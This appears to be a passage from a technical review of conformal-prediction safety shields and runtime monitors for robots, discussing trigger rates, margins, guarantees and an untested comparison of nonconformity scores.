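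The transition model expresses the dynamics as a weighted sum of pretrained neural networks and refits the weights during each episode. Successive transitions are not exchangeable, so the shield used adaptive conformal prediction, which adjusts the bound as new errors arrive. It collected errors for the first 100 steps of each episode before applying the bound. The failure level for Γ was 2%. At that level, the ordinary rank rule picks the second-largest of 100 errors, so a few unusual steps can strongly influence the initial bound.

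The table shows the share of steps in which the check in step 1 failed and so triggered the full verification.

| Robot | Goal | Button | Push | Circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 15.5% | 29.1% | 7.5% | 7.3% |
| Car | 18.1% | 27.5% | 25.7% | 7.3% |

These rates are an upper bound on how often the shield blocked actions, since it blocks nothing in the other 71% to 93% of steps. They do not measure how many actions it blocked, because the check depends on the robot's current distance from danger and runs before the policy proposes any action. After a trigger, all N actions may pass, or none.

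The check does not use the conformal bound, so in the same state, a shield with Γ = 0.01 would trigger as often as one with Γ = 1. Over a whole run, the shield with the larger bound might trigger less often because it steers the robot further away from obstacles. A very cautious shield could therefore have a low trigger rate.

The fixed distance in the tests was 0.275, which gives a rough estimate of when the margin would block every action. If L = 1 and the obstacles stand still, the current safety value in a triggered step is at most 0.275, and the robot can add less than 0.275 to it in one step. The predicted safety value is then below 0.55, so no action passes if Γ is 0.275 or more. Γ could be that large even if the position errors are small, because it includes errors in every component of the state.

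#### What happens when no action passes

In this design, the robot can still act when Γ is too large. The shield subtracts the same amount from every candidate action's predicted safety value, so the ranking stays the same. If no action passes, the robot takes the one with the largest predicted safety value. It then no longer chooses randomly among the best few, which leaves it less freedom to pursue the task. With a normalised score, the margin would vary from action to action and could change the ranking.

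The cost of blocking everything appears in the guarantee. If δ is the failure level and ε̄ is the long-run share of steps in which no action passes, Kwon and colleagues bound the average rate of violations by

δ + ε̄ · (1 − δ).

With δ = 2% and no passing action in 5% of steps, the bound is 6.9%. So a looser score weakens the guarantee as well as restricting the robot. The bound is pessimistic because it counts every step without a passing action as a violation. The action with the largest safety value will often be safe in those steps.

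Another difficulty is that the 2% level refers to all steps, but the shield uses the prediction only in triggered ones. In the Circle task, with a trigger rate of 7.3%, the error could exceed Γ in more than a quarter of the triggered steps without raising the overall miss rate above 2%. This could happen if contact or sharp turns near a boundary make the dynamics harder to predict. An engineer could calibrate on triggered transitions alone, but would need at least 49 of them to get a finite threshold at the 2% level.

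Return and violation rates give only indirect evidence of how restrictive the shield was. During training on the Point robot's goal task, the baseline had an average return of 16.4 and violated the constraint in 2.5% of steps. With the shield and a modified training objective, the return was between 12.8 and 16.4 and the violation rate between 2.0% and 2.3%, depending on the number of candidate actions. The experiment used only three random seeds, and the modified objective also affects both the return and the violation rate.

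Sampling more candidate actions did not consistently improve safety or return. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to large prediction errors, which they say widen the conformal interval and lead the shield to include many sampled actions. But a wider interval should make the shield include fewer actions under their formula, because a larger Γ lowers every candidate's result. Prediction errors can still lead to a poor ranking, because the shield may rank an action too high when it only appears to keep its distance.

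### Scoring the error in the safety value

The engineer can avoid the detour through the state error by calibrating the safety value itself, as the direct method for signal temporal logic does. The score is then

s = ν(x̂) − ν(x),

and the shield permits an action if ν(x̂) > q. If the score of the new transition is at most q, the true safety value is then positive. For the cart and the wall, ν is the distance to the wall, s is the signed position error, and q is 0.026 m.

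The resulting margin is never larger than the margin from a norm of the state error at the same α. Because ν is Lipschitz with constant L, each calibration score is at most L times the norm of the same transition's error. The same bound holds for the order statistics, so q is at most L times the threshold for the norm. If both the robot and an obstacle move, the score also depends on whether their errors add up or cancel, while a factor of 2 is the same in both cases.

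The threshold can even be negative. Suppose a model ignores friction and always predicts a position 0.03 m too far ahead, with the same spread as before. The 90% quantile of the signed error is then about −0.03 + 0.026 = −0.004 m. The shield can permit actions whose predicted position is up to 4 mm beyond the wall, because friction will stop the cart earlier. A ball centred on the prediction can only grow to cover this bias.

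In work on runtime verification, Lindemann and colleagues compared this direct approach with an indirect one that puts a ball around each predicted state and then takes the worst safety value over all the balls. They used both methods to predict whether a simulated F-16 would stay above 750 metres for the next 200 time steps, or two seconds, with 5,680 calibration trajectories and a failure level of 5%. In 100 test trajectories, the aircraft stayed above the limit every time either method predicted it would. The direct method's error bound held in 96 of the 100, close to the intended 95%. The indirect method gave lower, more cautious estimates of the safety value.

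Much of this caution comes from the union bound over the 200 steps. At each step's level of 0.025%, the rank rule selects the largest of the 5,680 errors, whereas the direct method uses the 5,397th smallest. The model predicted only altitude, so the region's shape in state space did not affect the result. The comparison also concerns a monitor, so it does not show how many more actions a shield would have permitted.

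When a failure is predicted, the indirect method lets an engineer see which part of a requirement is at risk and when, but it needs far more data than the direct method. In a second study, with a simulated car, Lindemann and colleagues had 200 calibration trajectories and used only the direct method.

#### One requirement at a time

Recalibrating for a new requirement takes little effort if the calibration transitions are still available. In the car study, the same predictor was used for two requirements, one on the car's distance from the centre of its lane and one on how quickly it returned there, and only the thresholds differed.

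Obstacles that change position are harder to handle. The error in the distance to a wall depends on the component of the position error perpendicular to that wall. If all the calibration walls lay to the north of the robot and a new one lies to the east, the old threshold may be too small, so the obstacle layouts in the calibration set have to be exchangeable with those the robot will meet. A score that depends only on the residual avoids this requirement if the residual's distribution is the same everywhere, as it is on the cart. The looser bound of Kwon and colleagues therefore has a practical advantage when the robot meets unanticipated layouts.

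A score based on the safety value misses most mismatches when used as a monitor. At α = 10%, the signed position error raises an alarm in 76% of transitions if a mismatch shifts the cart's position by two standard deviations towards the wall, but in only 0.05% if the shift is away from the wall. If only the velocity shifts, it raises an alarm in 10% of transitions, which is the same as the false-alarm rate. The Mahalanobis distance detects each of these shifts in 92% of transitions. Neither of the missed shifts makes the next position less safe, but a velocity error can become a position error one step later. Using the signed error for the shield and a different score for the monitor avoids this weakness, and both thresholds can be computed from the same calibration transitions.

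### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to vary only the score within one shield or planner and count how many actions are permitted. Such a test would compare, for example, ball, box and ellipsoid regions with the same transition model, calibration set and miscoverage level. The margins above follow from geometry, but their effect on a robot's performance remains largely untested.

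Several studies come close to testing how a region's shape affects which actions a shield permits. Marques and Berenson compared single and local factors within one planner and found that the single factor made the regions so large that no safe plan remained, but all the regions were ellipsoids. Johnstone and Cox compared two ways of setting an ellipsoid's size and did not vary its shape. Meyer and Xu varied the shape but judged the regions by volume and coverage. On their simulated data, the kernel regions were 9% to 33% smaller than the ellipses, but a region's size does not determine how far it extends towards any particular limit.

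In their work on planning among pedestrians, Lindemann and colleagues varied the planning horizon and the use of feedback but always used the Euclidean score. Their results still show how a planner can run out of options. In the driving test, planning all 60 steps in advance was infeasible, so the car planned ten steps ahead and replanned at every step. They also mention the freezing robot problem, in which predicted uncertainty becomes so large that a robot among people stops moving.

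*Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) varies the margin along a path. A neural network takes 20 features of each waypoint, including obstacle clearance, passage width and path curvature, and outputs a margin for that point. Training balances coverage against efficiency and task goals. Because the margin adapts to the surroundings, comparing this method with a fixed margin would not isolate the effect of how a score combines the components of a residual.

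The shield of Kwon and colleagues would suit the missing test because it already evaluates several candidate actions in each step that triggers it. An experimenter could count how many of the same candidates pass under each score. The experimenter would also need separate runs with each score, since a shield with a larger margin keeps the robot further from obstacles and may then have fewer actions to block.
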